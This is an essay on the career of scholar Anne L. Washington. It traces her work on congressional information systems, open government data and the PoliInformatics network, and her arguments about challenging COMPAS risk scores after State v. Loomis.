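# Anne L. Washington: from government information work to data policy scholarship

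## Training, early jobs and the information systems of Congress

Anne L. Washington is a computer scientist and librarian who studies how governments and other organizations with a public mission make and use digital records. Since 2025 she has been on the faculty of Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where she holds the Rothermere/Harmsworth associate professorship in technology policy, according to her Duke University faculty profile, *Anne L Washington*. Her field is public interest technology, the study and practice of technology meant to serve the public, including whom it serves and who decides.

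Three terms come up throughout Washington's work. Open government data are digital files that a government publishes for anyone to reuse. Algorithmic accountability is the effort to make those who build or use automated decision systems explain those systems and answer for their effects. A risk assessment score is a number that ranks a person by the estimated chance of a future event, such as a new arrest. Washington wrote about all three as a professor, having come to academia after nearly twenty years in software, finance and the legislative branch.

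### From Brown to the Library of Congress

Washington earned her first degree at Brown University, in computer science and also music, according to *Anne Washington*, her profile at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Her biographies give no year for the degree or for any of the jobs that followed it.

Washington's first employer was Apple, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet. *Anne L. Washington*, a page on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's website, places her in Apple's Claris division, which made application software. But according to *Bringing Big Data to Social Science*, a 2013 George Mason University article based on an interview with her, she began at start-up technology firms. Both accounts may be right, since Apple had set up Claris as a separate company in 1987. W3C also lists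 a period teaching English overseas, apparently between Apple and her next job.

That next job was in finance and lasted eight years. In *The Future of Identity in Financial Services*, her written testimony to a House task force, Washington (2019) described the employer only as a data-driven company in San Francisco. EPIC identifies it as Barclays Global Investors, an asset manager, and W3C also lists Wells Fargo Investment Advisors. Barclays bought the Wells Fargo business in the mid-1990s and built Barclays Global Investors on it, so the two names probably refer to one continuous job, which must have run past 1995.

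She traces her research interest to a corporate technology department, presumably this one. She told George Mason University that people at the start-ups ate catered meals, played with toys and worked extraordinary hours, while everyone at the corporation had taken the same time-management course and carried the same day planner. Her job was to combine information from these different ways of working into something coherent, which got her interested in "how we organize information into what is important and not important". She later took a master's degree in library and information science at Rutgers University (again undated).

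From there she went to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that provides research and analysis to members of Congress and their staff. She had grown up in Washington, D.C., hooked on political news, and told the Sanford School of Public Policy that she "wanted to learn how it all worked". In her testimony she said she had spent a decade in the legislative branch. The exact dates are unclear, but her job at Barclays means she arrived no earlier than the second half of the 1990s, and by 2013 she was an assistant professor at George Mason. Duke University's *Scholarly Works* includes a 2008 paper she wrote with several colleagues on measuring web use at four digital libraries, including the Library of Congress.

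Washington's doctorate is the first step in her career with a firm date. According to Duke University, she received it in 2012 from George Washington University, where she studied information systems and technology management in the School of Business. Her *Research Statement* (2020) lists a doctoral consortium in 2007 and a dissertation roundtable in 2008, so her doctoral work very likely overlapped with the job. The doctorate also gave her a second method, organizational ethnography, which uses observation, interviews and documents to learn how an organization's members work. She used it to study the organization she already knew.

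### Why Congress is hard to search

A legislative information system stores a legislature's bills, votes, reports and related records and lets people search them. Congress had two main ones in these years. A Library of Congress team put the public one, THOMAS, online in January 1995 at the direction of the new congressional leadership. According to the Library of Congress' *Thomas Search*, THOMAS started with the text of bills and soon added the Congressional Record, the official account of what members say and do on the floor, and a database called Bill Summary & Status. The other system ran on Congress's internal network and took the generic name, Legislative Information System (LIS). The Congressional Research Service recommended both to staff in its primer, *Legislative Research in Congressional Offices*.

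The division into databases affects what a search finds. Bill Summary & Status holds facts about a bill, such as its sponsors, titles, actions taken and detailed history. The text of the bill is in a separate database, Bill Text. When the Library of Congress revised THOMAS for the 111th Congress (2009–2010), it pointed the quick search on the home page at Bill Summary & Status. A user who entered a phrase from the middle of a bill there would not have been searching the bill's text.

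Some of the difficulty comes from the subject, and better software would not remove it. In *Beyond Transparency*, a study of legislative websites, Griffith (2006) compared them with an online passport application. The applicant has one defined task, and the system guides them through it and stops them if they miss a step. A legislative system has no defined end point. One user may want a representative's email address, while another wants to know what parliament is doing to secure the supply of natural gas, and only that user can tell when the answer is good enough. The vocabulary is also misleading. A "second reading" rarely involves reading anything, and a bill passed under "suspension of the rules" still has to follow very specific rules.

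Members of Congress often move a bill forward by putting its text inside a bigger bill. The original bill's record may then show no further action, even though its provisions become law under another number. Griffith called this a major problem for THOMAS because the system did not connect the two records automatically, so someone had to notice the merger and enter the link.

### Five criteria for a legislative website

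Jeffrey Griffith had done that study as a Fulbright scholar at the European Parliament, from January to May 2006. The next year he and Washington put the argument more compactly in a conference paper, *Legislative Information Websites* (Washington and Griffith, 2007). The paper argued that it was no longer enough for legislatures to put documents online, and that an authoritative system had to meet the highest possible standards of accuracy, timeliness, completeness, clarity and context. Context, the least obvious of these, covers what a reader needs to understand a document that is already correct, current and complete, such as the purpose of a measure or the effect of a given vote on it.

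They applied the criteria to the systems of the European Parliament and the US Congress, the two legislatures in Griffith's study, where the findings appear system by system. The European side had two trackers, the Parliament's L'Oeil and the European Commission's PreLex.

| Criterion | THOMAS | L'Oeil and PreLex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accurate | Generally accurate, though differences between the two weaken their authority |
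| Timeliness | Timely | Timely, though L'Oeil's summaries take a while to prepare |
| Completeness | Most documents and actions linked from one page per bill; many committee sources missing; weak on bills merged into others | Users must consult both; neither links to key committee and plenary pages |
| Clarity | Summaries for every version of a bill | L'Oeil's summaries are a strong point |
| Context | Summaries offer no background or comparison; explanations of procedure sit elsewhere on the site | L'Oeil's summaries give political and substantive background; explanations of procedure mostly sit elsewhere |

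Congress does well on the first two criteria and badly on the last. Much of the missing context was on the websites of congressional committees, where Griffith found hearing transcripts, schedules and policy background. But each committee arranged its site differently, and old files could be at risk when the chair or the majority changed. He attributed much of the trouble to how legislatures are organized. A legislature has many offices that compete with one another and serve different constituencies, and its website can end up arranged around those offices.

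The second half of the 2007 paper is a case study of how Congress had built the five criteria into the design of its legislative data in XML, a markup language that labels each part of a document so that a program can identify, for example, a sponsor's name or a section heading. Congress had begun work on a shared XML standard for its documents in 1997, according to the Government Publishing Office's *Data Standardization*. The labels help with accuracy and completeness because a program can check whether a required part is there, but how they supply context is less clear, since somebody still has to write it.

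Griffith judged the systems mainly from their pages, and he reprinted dozens of them so that readers could check his verdicts. He also talked to staff and citizens, and he urged legislatures to test their sites on real users, as the LIS team already did before each major release. But such an inspection cannot establish what people do when they need an answer before a vote. Washington had been exploring that question for a while. A conference paper she published in *Discussing Design* (Washington, 2006) dealt with how the features of a search interface support job tasks in an institutional repository, an organization's own digital archive. Her dissertation then examined the question on Capitol Hill.

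### How staffers searched

Washington's dissertation, *Search Practices in the United States Congress*, is a field study of legislative staffers in the House and the Senate. She interviewed and observed them, collected documents, and examined the search interfaces of six legislative systems. She asked what legislative information staffers needed, how they chose among systems, and how their searches on three high-profile bills of the 111th Congress had gone. She analyzed the evidence using analytic induction, in which a researcher forms a tentative explanation from the first cases and revises it whenever a new case does not fit.

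Congress suits such a study because its records are unusually open. Most organizations keep their archives in house, on systems that outsiders never see. Legislative information is public and free of copyright, and Washington counted at least ten internal, commercial and internet systems that carried it. This range helped staff but also complicated their searches, because by 2009 they had to choose which system to use. When Congress was planning its internal system, the designers had written on the House Rules Committee's page *User Interface(s)* that staff would be able to find information without having to know where it was stored.

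Washington found that staffers searched to make sense of the legislative process, and that events in that process determined whether they needed to search comprehensively, identify a document quickly, or select exactly the right source. Because the same event reaches many offices at once, many people search in parallel, which Washington called "collective search". When a committee releases a new version of a major bill, for example, people in scores of offices may search for it separately within the same hour. Research on information retrieval had mostly dealt with other kinds of searchers, namely individuals with private questions and collaborators who knowingly share a search.

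The interfaces served only part of this activity. They favored known-item searching, where users already know which document they want and can name it, and made other needs harder to meet. Staffers had adjusted their habits to work around these barriers, but Washington concluded that the search infrastructure still compromised in-depth retrieval of legislative history, the record of how a law's text developed.

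Suppose a staffer in 2009 wants to know who sponsored the Financial Services Regulatory Relief Act of 2006 and when it became law. The staffer knows the title, looks it up in Bill Summary & Status, and in about a minute has one record with the sponsor, the dates and links to the versions of the text.

The second question is who added a particular sentence to the act, and why. The sentence applies certain standards and limits both to investments that a national bank makes directly and to those its subsidiaries make. This real case comes from slides on legislative research by the Federal Depository Library Program, which supplies government publications to libraries. Bill Summary & Status doesn't help here because it omits the bill's text. The staffer has to search Bill Text instead, and choose the search words carefully, because most of the sentence is stock legal phrasing found in many bills.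 A well-chosen search returns several versions of the act. The staffer opens them in order until the sentence appears, and learns that it came from a House amendment to the Senate's bill.

That gives the chamber and a rough date, but not the reason. To find the reason, the staffer has to read the House debate in the Congressional Record, then look for any earlier House bill with the same wording, since a committee report on that bill might explain it. If nobody has recorded a link between the two bills, the staffer must guess that the earlier one exists.

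A qualitative study like Washington's can show how such searches go wrong, but not how often they do or how much of a staffer's week the searches take up. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she had built legislative information systems in Congress herself, which presumably helped her understand what she was watching and may also have influenced which faults she noticed. Still, her finding about legislative history fits Griffith's complaint about merged bills, which he had reached in a different way.

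Washington blamed the search page only in part. She ended the dissertation with what she called an information alignment framework, in which good search depends on a balance between searchers' practices, the systems, the archives and the interface design. On that view, a cleaner search box would have done little for the staffer with the banking question while the archive held no record of which bills had been incorporated into others.

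## Open government data research, from George Mason to the NSF CAREER award

By January 2012, the year she received her doctorate, Washington was giving talks as a George Mason University researcher, according to her *Research Statement*. She was an assistant professor at the School of Public Policy in Arlington, Virginia, and EPIC describes her as a core faculty member in the Organization Development and Knowledge Management program. Knowledge management is how an organization keeps track of what its members know. She told George Mason University that one of the field's key phrases is "If we only knew what we knew". She found Congress fascinating because everyone there knows the knowledge exists but nobody can find it.

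For her dissertation, Washington observed people inside Congress looking for its records. At George Mason, she began studying people outside government, who have only the files it chooses to publish.

Part of this work was technical. Washington served in two W3C groups, the E-Government Interest Group and the Government Linked Data Working Group, as an invited expert, meaning a participant who does not represent a member organization. Linked data gives each thing a dataset describes, such as an agency or a bill, its own web address, so that other datasets can point to it. In January 2012 she spoke to the Linked Data group about the stability of linked government data. Stability matters because an agency that rearranges its website can break every outside reference to its records. A week later she moderated a panel on XML and metadata standards at a House of Representatives conference on legislative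 data, and she returned to the conference in 2013 and 2014.

### PoliInformatics

Research on Congress has concentrated on what happens on the floor of the House and Senate. Washington explained that the Congressional Record and voting records were available, "so these are the questions people ask". Scholars often worked alone, with data sets as small as the Record for a single session. Meanwhile, the government had begun to publish much more, following a 2009 open government directive and later initiatives by congressional committees. Researchers could now hope to use whole legislative histories, committee records, witness testimony, agency reports and public comments on proposed rules, but no individual could work through this material without computational methods.

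In 2013 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Washington and John Wilkerson, a political scientist at the University of Washington, a grant to do something about this (Smith, Cardie and colleagues, 2014, *Overview of the 2014 NLP Unshared Task in PoliInformatics*). It was a Research Coordination Network grant, which funds efforts to bring researchers together. The network was called PoliInformatics, short for political informatics.

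The plan covered three years. In the first, Washington and Wilkerson would build a repository of government text, video and audio, and encourage social scientists and computer scientists to use it to write papers for their own fields. In the second, everyone who had written one would attend a workshop to find research partners, and in the third, the new partners would present their results at another workshop. The grant also called for a learning module to teach computational skills to future social scientists and policy analysts.

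Washington also expected the public to benefit. In 2013 she said the United States was far behind the European Union, where anyone could click on a bill and see its schedule, its supporters, how coalitions had formed and what members had said. Her account was generous, since Griffith had found the European record split between two trackers.

### The unshared task

The network's steering committee met in February 2013 and chose the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as its first subject. In January 2014 it released a collection of documents and invited specialists in natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language, to experiment with it.

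Researchers in that field often compete in "shared tasks". The organizers prepare a set of correct answers, define exactly what a program will receive and what it must produce, and score the entries automatically. The PoliInformatics organizers had no money to create the correct answers and no clear idea of what a good result would look like. So they held what Smith (2014), in *Call for participation*, called an "unshared" task, with common data, an open-ended prompt and no numerical score. Teams had until mid-April to submit a short paper and, if they wished, a demonstration. A panel of judges would then publish reviews, looking above all for work that might lead to collaboration between the disciplines.

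The prompt had two parts. The first, "Who was the financial crisis?", covered the people and organizations involved in the government's response, from lobbyists and witnesses to the regulated industries, and the connections among them. The second, "What was the financial crisis?", covered its causes, the proposed reforms, the arguments over them, and the policies the government adopted and their impact.

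The documents came from several parts of government:

- minutes and transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve
- the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, plus the transcript of its first public hearing
- two congressional committee reports on the crisis
- 114 congressional hearings, already divided by speaker
- six major financial and economic laws, including the 2008 bank rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010
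- every version of every bill introduced in the 110th and 111th Congresses (2007–2010)

Even this collection depended on what was public at the time. The Federal Reserve releases its transcripts only after five years, so the 2008 transcripts, from the worst year of the crisis, came out around the time of the competition. William Li, a participant, shared them with the others.

Smith and colleagues report that forty teams registered and ten submitted papers, although their conclusion counts forty participants on ten teams. Half of the papers used the Federal Reserve material. One team placed committee members on a scale from hawks, who worry most about inflation, to doves. Another separated statements that took a position from shorter remarks that only agreed or disagreed, and used the difference to measure how alike members were. A third tracked how the committee's topics changed over time.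 The other two combined the transcripts with hearings and commission documents, one to identify experts on particular subjects and the other to summarize their content on a suspected cause, such as subprime lending.

Four of the remaining papers dealt with relationships. Two extracted networks of names from the documents, one of them to examine whether a bank's social connections were related to its access to bailout money. The third looked for signs of influence and changes of opinion in the hearings. The fourth compared hearings with British and American news coverage to see whether the press led politicians or followed them.

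The tenth paper, by Li, David Larochelle and Andrew Lo, was closest to Washington's earlier work. They traced passages in the bank rescue, Dodd-Frank and the health reform legislation back to bills introduced in the same two Congresses. A program that detects reused text can at least identify possible links between merged bills that THOMAS did not make automatically, though a person still has to remove matches on stock phrasing.

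Smith and colleagues considered the task a success in attracting interest, but they wrote their overview before the judges had finished reading, so it describes what the teams tried and contains little about how well it worked. It is also hard to tell whether lasting partnerships followed. Washington convened a PoliInformatics short course at the American Political Science Association's meeting that August. The second workshop was delayed. The original plan implied a date around 2015 or 2016, but an undated University of Washington page, *PoliInformatics*, listed it for the summer of 2017, with journalists added to the participants. One later article, published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2021, fits the network's aims. It used 90 terabytes of archived government web pages to measure legislators' attitudes and behavior, extending the study of Congress well beyond floor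 votes. Duke University lists Washington among the article's contributors.

### Combining government files

PoliInformatics treated more data as plainly a good thing. Washington was more cautious in an article of the same period, "Government information policy in the era of big data", which appeared in the *Review of Policy Research* in 2014. She argued there that reliable public sector information is a pivotal source for big data, and her example was the postal code. A post office creates codes to deliver mail, but companies and researchers have found them crucial for predicting the demographics of the people who live at an address. (In January of that year she had also moderated a forum on big data for the US Postal Service's inspector general.)

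The article warned that confidentiality may be at risk when someone combines government information with other sources. Suppose a clinic releases a list of visits without names but includes each patient's postal code, date of birth and sex. A voter list may carry the same three facts next to a name. If only one voter in a postal code has a given birth date and sex, anyone with both lists can probably identify the patient, though neither list is enough alone. An agency therefore cannot judge the risk from its own data alone, because the risk depends on what other organizations have released or will release.

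Much of the files' usefulness also comes from this ability to combine them. In a book chapter on federal information, which Duke lists under both 2015 and 2016, Washington asked whether agencies were producing data that could be combined at all. Consistency between sources requires common standards, and it was not clear that the push for digital government had produced any. The problem also arose in a 2015 conference paper, which applied social network analysis to historical data on local government administration and attributed the public sector's slow progress in analytics to information locked in legacy formats.

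### What a file format allows

Washington's 2017 conference paper, "Open government data and file formats", was an exploratory case study of data.gov, the US government's catalog of open data. Its premise was that a file's format limits which programs can read it and what people can then do with it. An agency that picks a format is therefore also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how far outsiders can work with its data.

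If an agency publishes a list of 3,000 federal grants as a PDF, a reader who wants to know how much money went to Massachusetts can open it on almost any phone or computer, read it and search for "Massachusetts". But she can't sort the rows or add up a column. She has to copy out the amounts one by one, or extract the table with a program and then check that the columns aren't scrambled.

If the agency publishes a CSV file instead, which is plain text with commas between the columns, she can open it in a spreadsheet and have the total in a minute. She can also match it to a file of population by postal code and work out dollars per resident. But the spreadsheet may treat the Cambridge postal code 02139 as a number and drop the zero, and then the match fails for every grant in Massachusetts. A third choice, JSON, is a format for exchanging data between programs. It could keep each grant together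 with all its later amendments, but it would be of little use to a reader who doesn't write code.

The 2017 study found that the formats on data.gov had limited potential for collaboration, but that people with a wide range of skills could open the files. These findings may be related, since the formats that are easiest to open often let readers do the least with the data. The paper used its findings to make suggestions for future open data policy, and it also considered the drawbacks of judging open data by format. One drawback is that a well-chosen format doesn't help if nobody has explained what the columns mean. Another is that a catalog of files contains no record of who needed them.

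### Who the users are supposed to be

By then Washington had a second NSF grant, "Digital Strategy of Open Data Suppliers". *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form George Mason's president submitted to a House committee, lists the grant at $126,125 for September 2016 to August 2018 (Cabrera, 2016). The grant supported a 2019 conference paper, *Who Do You Think We Are?*, about the people federal officials had in mind when they released data.

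The paper took its central idea, the "data public," from research on the public sphere. A data public consists of people who actively construct narratives with openly available digital sources, a narrower group than everyone who might visit a government website. It would include the journalists who used public records to test a criminal risk score, a case Washington had written about in 2017.

To find out whether policy was written with such people in mind, the researchers analyzed how federal policy documents described potential users. They derived their categories inductively from reports that agencies had to produce on their digital strategies. From these they developed a taxonomy of the people mentioned and a set of propositions about which characteristics predict that someone will reuse data, which they left for later researchers to test. The reports show whom agencies expected to use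 the data, but not whether those people used it.

In the November 2020 article "Uncertain risk", Washington looked at the exchange from the user's side. She started from the premise that open data resources contain few signals of whether they are suitable for analysis. In economics, a signal helps a buyer judge quality when the seller knows more, as a warranty does for a used car. Someone who downloads a government file is in a similar position to the buyer. The agency may know that one office stopped reporting in March, or that the definition of a "case" changed halfway through the year, even though the file looks complete.

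Washington used economic theory to build a framework for describing the uncertainty that these users face. Her title also recalls economists' distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. An analyst who knows that 5% of the records are wrong can allow for the errors, but one who has no idea how many are wrong cannot, and may not realize there are any. A framework of this kind helps identify what information is missing, but finding out how often the gaps spoil an analysis would take a study of actual users.

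### The CAREER award

An NSF CAREER award, a grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching, funded Washington's largest plan for studying users. EPIC's biography, written when she was at New York University, calls it a five-year grant on open government data. Her biographies do not give its start date or amount. It is not among the grants George Mason listed in September 2016, so it presumably came later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, it also funded her Digital Interests Lab.

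According to the award's abstract, as reproduced on the grant records website Grantome, years of legislation and administrative projects had created a steady supply of open data, but agencies lacked tools for assessing demand. The project aimed to measure that demand and find ways to improve reuse. It would model the experience of open data users to check common assumptions about who they are, what they find relevant and how well they understand data.

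The abstract describes a "data supply chain" that runs from those who release data to those who consume it. If a file goes unused, the fault could lie anywhere along the chain. The agency may have released data nobody wanted, or people may have wanted the data but been unable to use it in the form released. Downloads would be low in both cases, but the remedies are different.

Washington planned three empirical studies, each reflecting government data projects at a different stage of maturity. They were meant to show how the digital material relates to the way people practice data science. The design combined inductive research, the approach of her dissertation, with deductive research, which tests expectations against evidence and was informed here by ethnography. She hoped to contribute to what the abstract calls the emerging field of data usability, and suggested that the findings might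 also apply to open research and open science.

The education plan aimed to improve data literacy in the classroom and at work. Its outreach targeted professionals who may have no STEM training but could still contribute to a data project. The congressional staffers in her dissertation are a good example. Few could have written a program to compare two bills, but they knew when a committee was likely to release a new version and why the old one still mattered.

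## The Data & Society fellowship and the turn to algorithmic accountability

In an interview that Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy published after she arrived in 2025, Washington recalled that she at first thought the algorithmic accountability movement was a distraction. Then, in a conversation at a privacy event, she realized that her peers had all had good experiences with digital tools and she had not. She decided she could help uncover "when and how these tools malfunction, for whom, and why". She also worried that uneven experiences could stall adoption of technology she believed in.

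Washington was speaking from memory and didn't name the tools or date the event, so it is unclear whether the conversation came before or after her first work on the subject. She did that work during a 2016–2017 fellowship at Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. She was still at George Mason and continued her open data studies during the fellowship.

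Her project was on what she called data science reasoning, meaning arguments that support or dispute a prediction based on how the technology works. Suppose a city uses a program to choose which restaurants to inspect, and the program ranks a restaurant near city hall first. The owner can say that her kitchen is clean, but she might also learn that the program was built on past inspections and that inspectors used to visit restaurants near city hall twice as often as others. She can then argue, without reading any code, that her ranking may partly reflect the inspectors' habits, because more visits mean more recorded violations.

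In *Data Science Reasoning*, a talk she gave with other fellows that June, Washington (2017) discussed the risks of efficiency and optimization. She said technology experts and policy makers struggled to talk to each other because they had no common language for data science. Her main example became a dispute over criminal risk scores that had begun the previous summer.

### COMPAS and its errors

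COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment tool developed by the company Northpointe. It uses a defendant's criminal record and questionnaire answers to score several risks from 1 to 10, including the risk of committing another crime. Race is not an input, according to The Washington Post (2016).

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of these scores, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, it got two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials consulted them when deciding whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in roughly 4% of a sample they checked. They treated a medium or high score (5 or above)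 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so the results depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

ProPublica had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. The first two rows below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
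| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Of those not rearrested, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Some of these numbers are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders when they built the dataset. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and also lowers the rates in the last row. The error rates in the third and fourth rows, on which ProPublica based its charge of bias, barely change.

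Northpointe denied the charge. According to the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton in the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, the company reanalyzed the data and replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants (the comparison in the last row). ProPublica answered that this was how the tool's customers, mainly judges, saw it, and that things looked very different to a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal.

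Both sides can be right about the numbers. For example, a score could be equally reliable in two hypothetical groups of 100 people each, with 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers reoffending in both.

In group A, 75 people score high, of whom 45 reoffend and 30 do not. Five of the 25 low scorers also reoffend. So 50 people do not reoffend, and the score wrongly flags 30 of them, or 60%. In group B, only 25 people score high, of whom 15 reoffend and 10 do not. Another 15 reoffend among the 75 low scorers. So 70 people do not reoffend, and the score wrongly flags 10 of them, or 14%.

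The general relationship follows from the definitions:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders who did not score high. If two groups have the same v but different p, they can't also have the same false positive rate and the same m, unless high scores are never wrong. A better formula would not remove this conflict. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and a defendant awaiting trial may reasonably choose differently from the official deciding on release.

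Washington counted nearly 230 publications between May 2016 and December 2017 that cited ProPublica's articles, its data or Northpointe's reply. She concluded that fairness "requires interpretation", citing a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three reasonable definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once. Most of this work dealt with groups, but a defendant at sentencing needs to know what he can say about his own score.

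### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five counts. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court then ordered a presentence report, which gives a judge background on the defendant. The report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales.

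The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. Even so, the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures. He had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS made its predictions from group data. He objected to the use of gender in the calculation as well.

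In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, the justices distinguished Loomis's case from earlier ones in which a judge had relied on material the defendant never saw. Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions and their answers, one of which was that he had 12 previous arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

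On group data, the court reasoned that a score is only one of many factors and that judges can disregard it when it doesn't fit the defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. The court also accepted that including gender made the scores more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on gender.

But the court also restricted how judges could use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor can a score be the deciding factor in whether a person could live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge that:

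- the company has kept its weighting of factors and its calculations secret
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
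- the corrections department was the intended user, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole

The justices had trouble understanding the tool. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

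### How to argue with an algorithm

In *How to Argue with an Algorithm*, Washington (2017) disputed the court's idea of what it takes to challenge a score. The justices had asked whether Loomis could check the data that went into COMPAS. Washington argued that what the software did with the data mattered just as much, and that the justices had ignored it.

Suppose Loomis checks the 21 answers and finds no errors. He now knows that the software had the right number of arrests, but not how much those arrests raised his score or whether they would have counted for less if he had been ten years older. If the software gives arrests too much weight, the score can be wrong even though every answer is right.

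A defendant also needs to know who he is being ranked against, because his score depends on them. If his answers add up to 40 points, he might have more points than 75% of people booked into a county jail, which would put him at 8 out of 10. Among people entering state prison, the same 40 points might put him at 5. Washington argued that people can't work out how an algorithm ranked them unless they know why it placed them in a certain group and what criteria control the ranking.

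In Loomis's case, a defense expert, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing judge didn't know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The state believed that COMPAS compared men with other men, while Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor. Loomis could not have settled this disagreement by checking his own answers.

She presented the argument to technology lawyers at the University of Colorado Law School in February 2018. Her slides, which appear in Silicon Flatirons' *Algorithmic Accountability*, start from an earlier Wisconsin ruling that no one is better placed than the defendant to "refute, supplement or explain" a presentence report. That makes sense if the report gets his work history wrong, but Washington said that when an algorithm produced part of the report, the defense could do none of those things without comparative data.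 The court had an advantage in interpreting the score, presumably because a judge sees the scores of many defendants.

Her article offers defense lawyers arguments to use instead. She identified three recurring themes in the academic debate: mathematical definitions of fairness, models that people can interpret, and the choice of comparison group. Each theme suggests questions that a lawyer could ask at a hearing, such as which mistakes the tool makes most often and for whom, which answers raised the client's score most, or when and where the developers collected the data on the people he is ranked against.

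Washington then added her own arguments, based on the organization that uses the tool. She held that the agency that bought the risk assessment is in the best position to justify how one person's result fits an algorithm designed for its administrative needs. So a lawyer should also ask about procurement, implementation and training, including why the agency bought the tool and for which decisions, whether anyone tested it on local people first, and what interviewers learn about scoring an ambiguous answer. Her dissertation had similarly found that the trouble with searching Congress's records lay only partly in the software.

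The talk also proposed checking the tool itself by running it on test data, then publishing open data to prove the check took place. ProPublica's dataset is a good argument for publishing the data. Hundreds of researchers used it to examine COMPAS, and one of them eventually found a mistake ProPublica had made.

### Would it have helped Loomis?

Washington's charge that the court ignored the computation is a little harsh. The justices agreed with Loomis that the scores don't show how the program uses information, and they required warnings about the secrecy and the national sample. But Washington has the stronger argument about what those warnings give a defendant. They are addressed to the judge, and a defendant who reads them learns that the national sample could be a problem, but not whether it raised his score from a 6 to an 8.

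The court's stronger answer is that the score made no difference. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the justices found that he had given it little or no weight. If so, comparative data would not have changed the outcome for Loomis. But such a statement is hard to verify after the fact, and the distinction behind it is thin. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and a defendant would have trouble proving which a judge had done.

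Group data also have limits as evidence about individuals. A lawyer could use the Broward figures to tell a judge that 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had received a medium or high score. That is a good reason to distrust the tool, but it doesn't show that her client's score was wrong.

Trade secrecy is another obstacle, since Northpointe has a commercial interest in keeping its formula from competitors and the Wisconsin court did not make it disclose anything. Washington's approach avoids part of this problem because much of what she wants from the agency isn't the formula. An agency can explain its reasons for buying the tool, describe its training and publish the distribution of local scores without revealing any weights. ProPublica, for example, got its data from a sheriff's office. But Washington also said that people need to know the criteria that control the rankings,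 which the company keeps secret. One compromise is to let outsiders audit the software, which *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process*, a 2020 article in the *Michigan State Law Review*, included among its principles for sentencing.

The agency may not even have the answers. Ellen Goodman, who was on the same panel in Colorado, reported on 43 open records requests to public agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs (COMPAS was not among them). Twenty-five agencies provided nothing or said they had no such documents, and six never responded. Only one gave a very complete answer, with everything except the code. Goodman found that vendors gave governments very little documentation and that governments weren't insisting on more. Without that documentation, an agency can't justify an individual's score, however well the lawyer frames the question. Goodman proposed requiring it in the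 purchase contract, which fits Washington's emphasis on procurement.

### Reception and the courts since

Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) had already argued, within months of the ruling, that the court failed to protect due process. Washington's article was more of a practical guide, and lawyers received it that way. In April 2019, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *How to argue with the COMPAS Algorithm* told defense lawyers that she "has done the hard work for you". On the legal website FindLaw, William Vogeler summarized her criticism of the court for practicing lawyers. Both pieces recommend trying her arguments, but neither shows that any judge has accepted them.

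The article's date is uncertain. Duke dates it October 1, 2017, but Washington's listing on SSRN, an online repository of research papers, is dated February 4, 2019, and describes the article as accepted for publication. The website of Critical Race Digital Studies gives April 2019. Publication in early 2019 seems more likely, since the public defender's office called the article new that April. The 2017 date may come from how the journal numbers its volumes.

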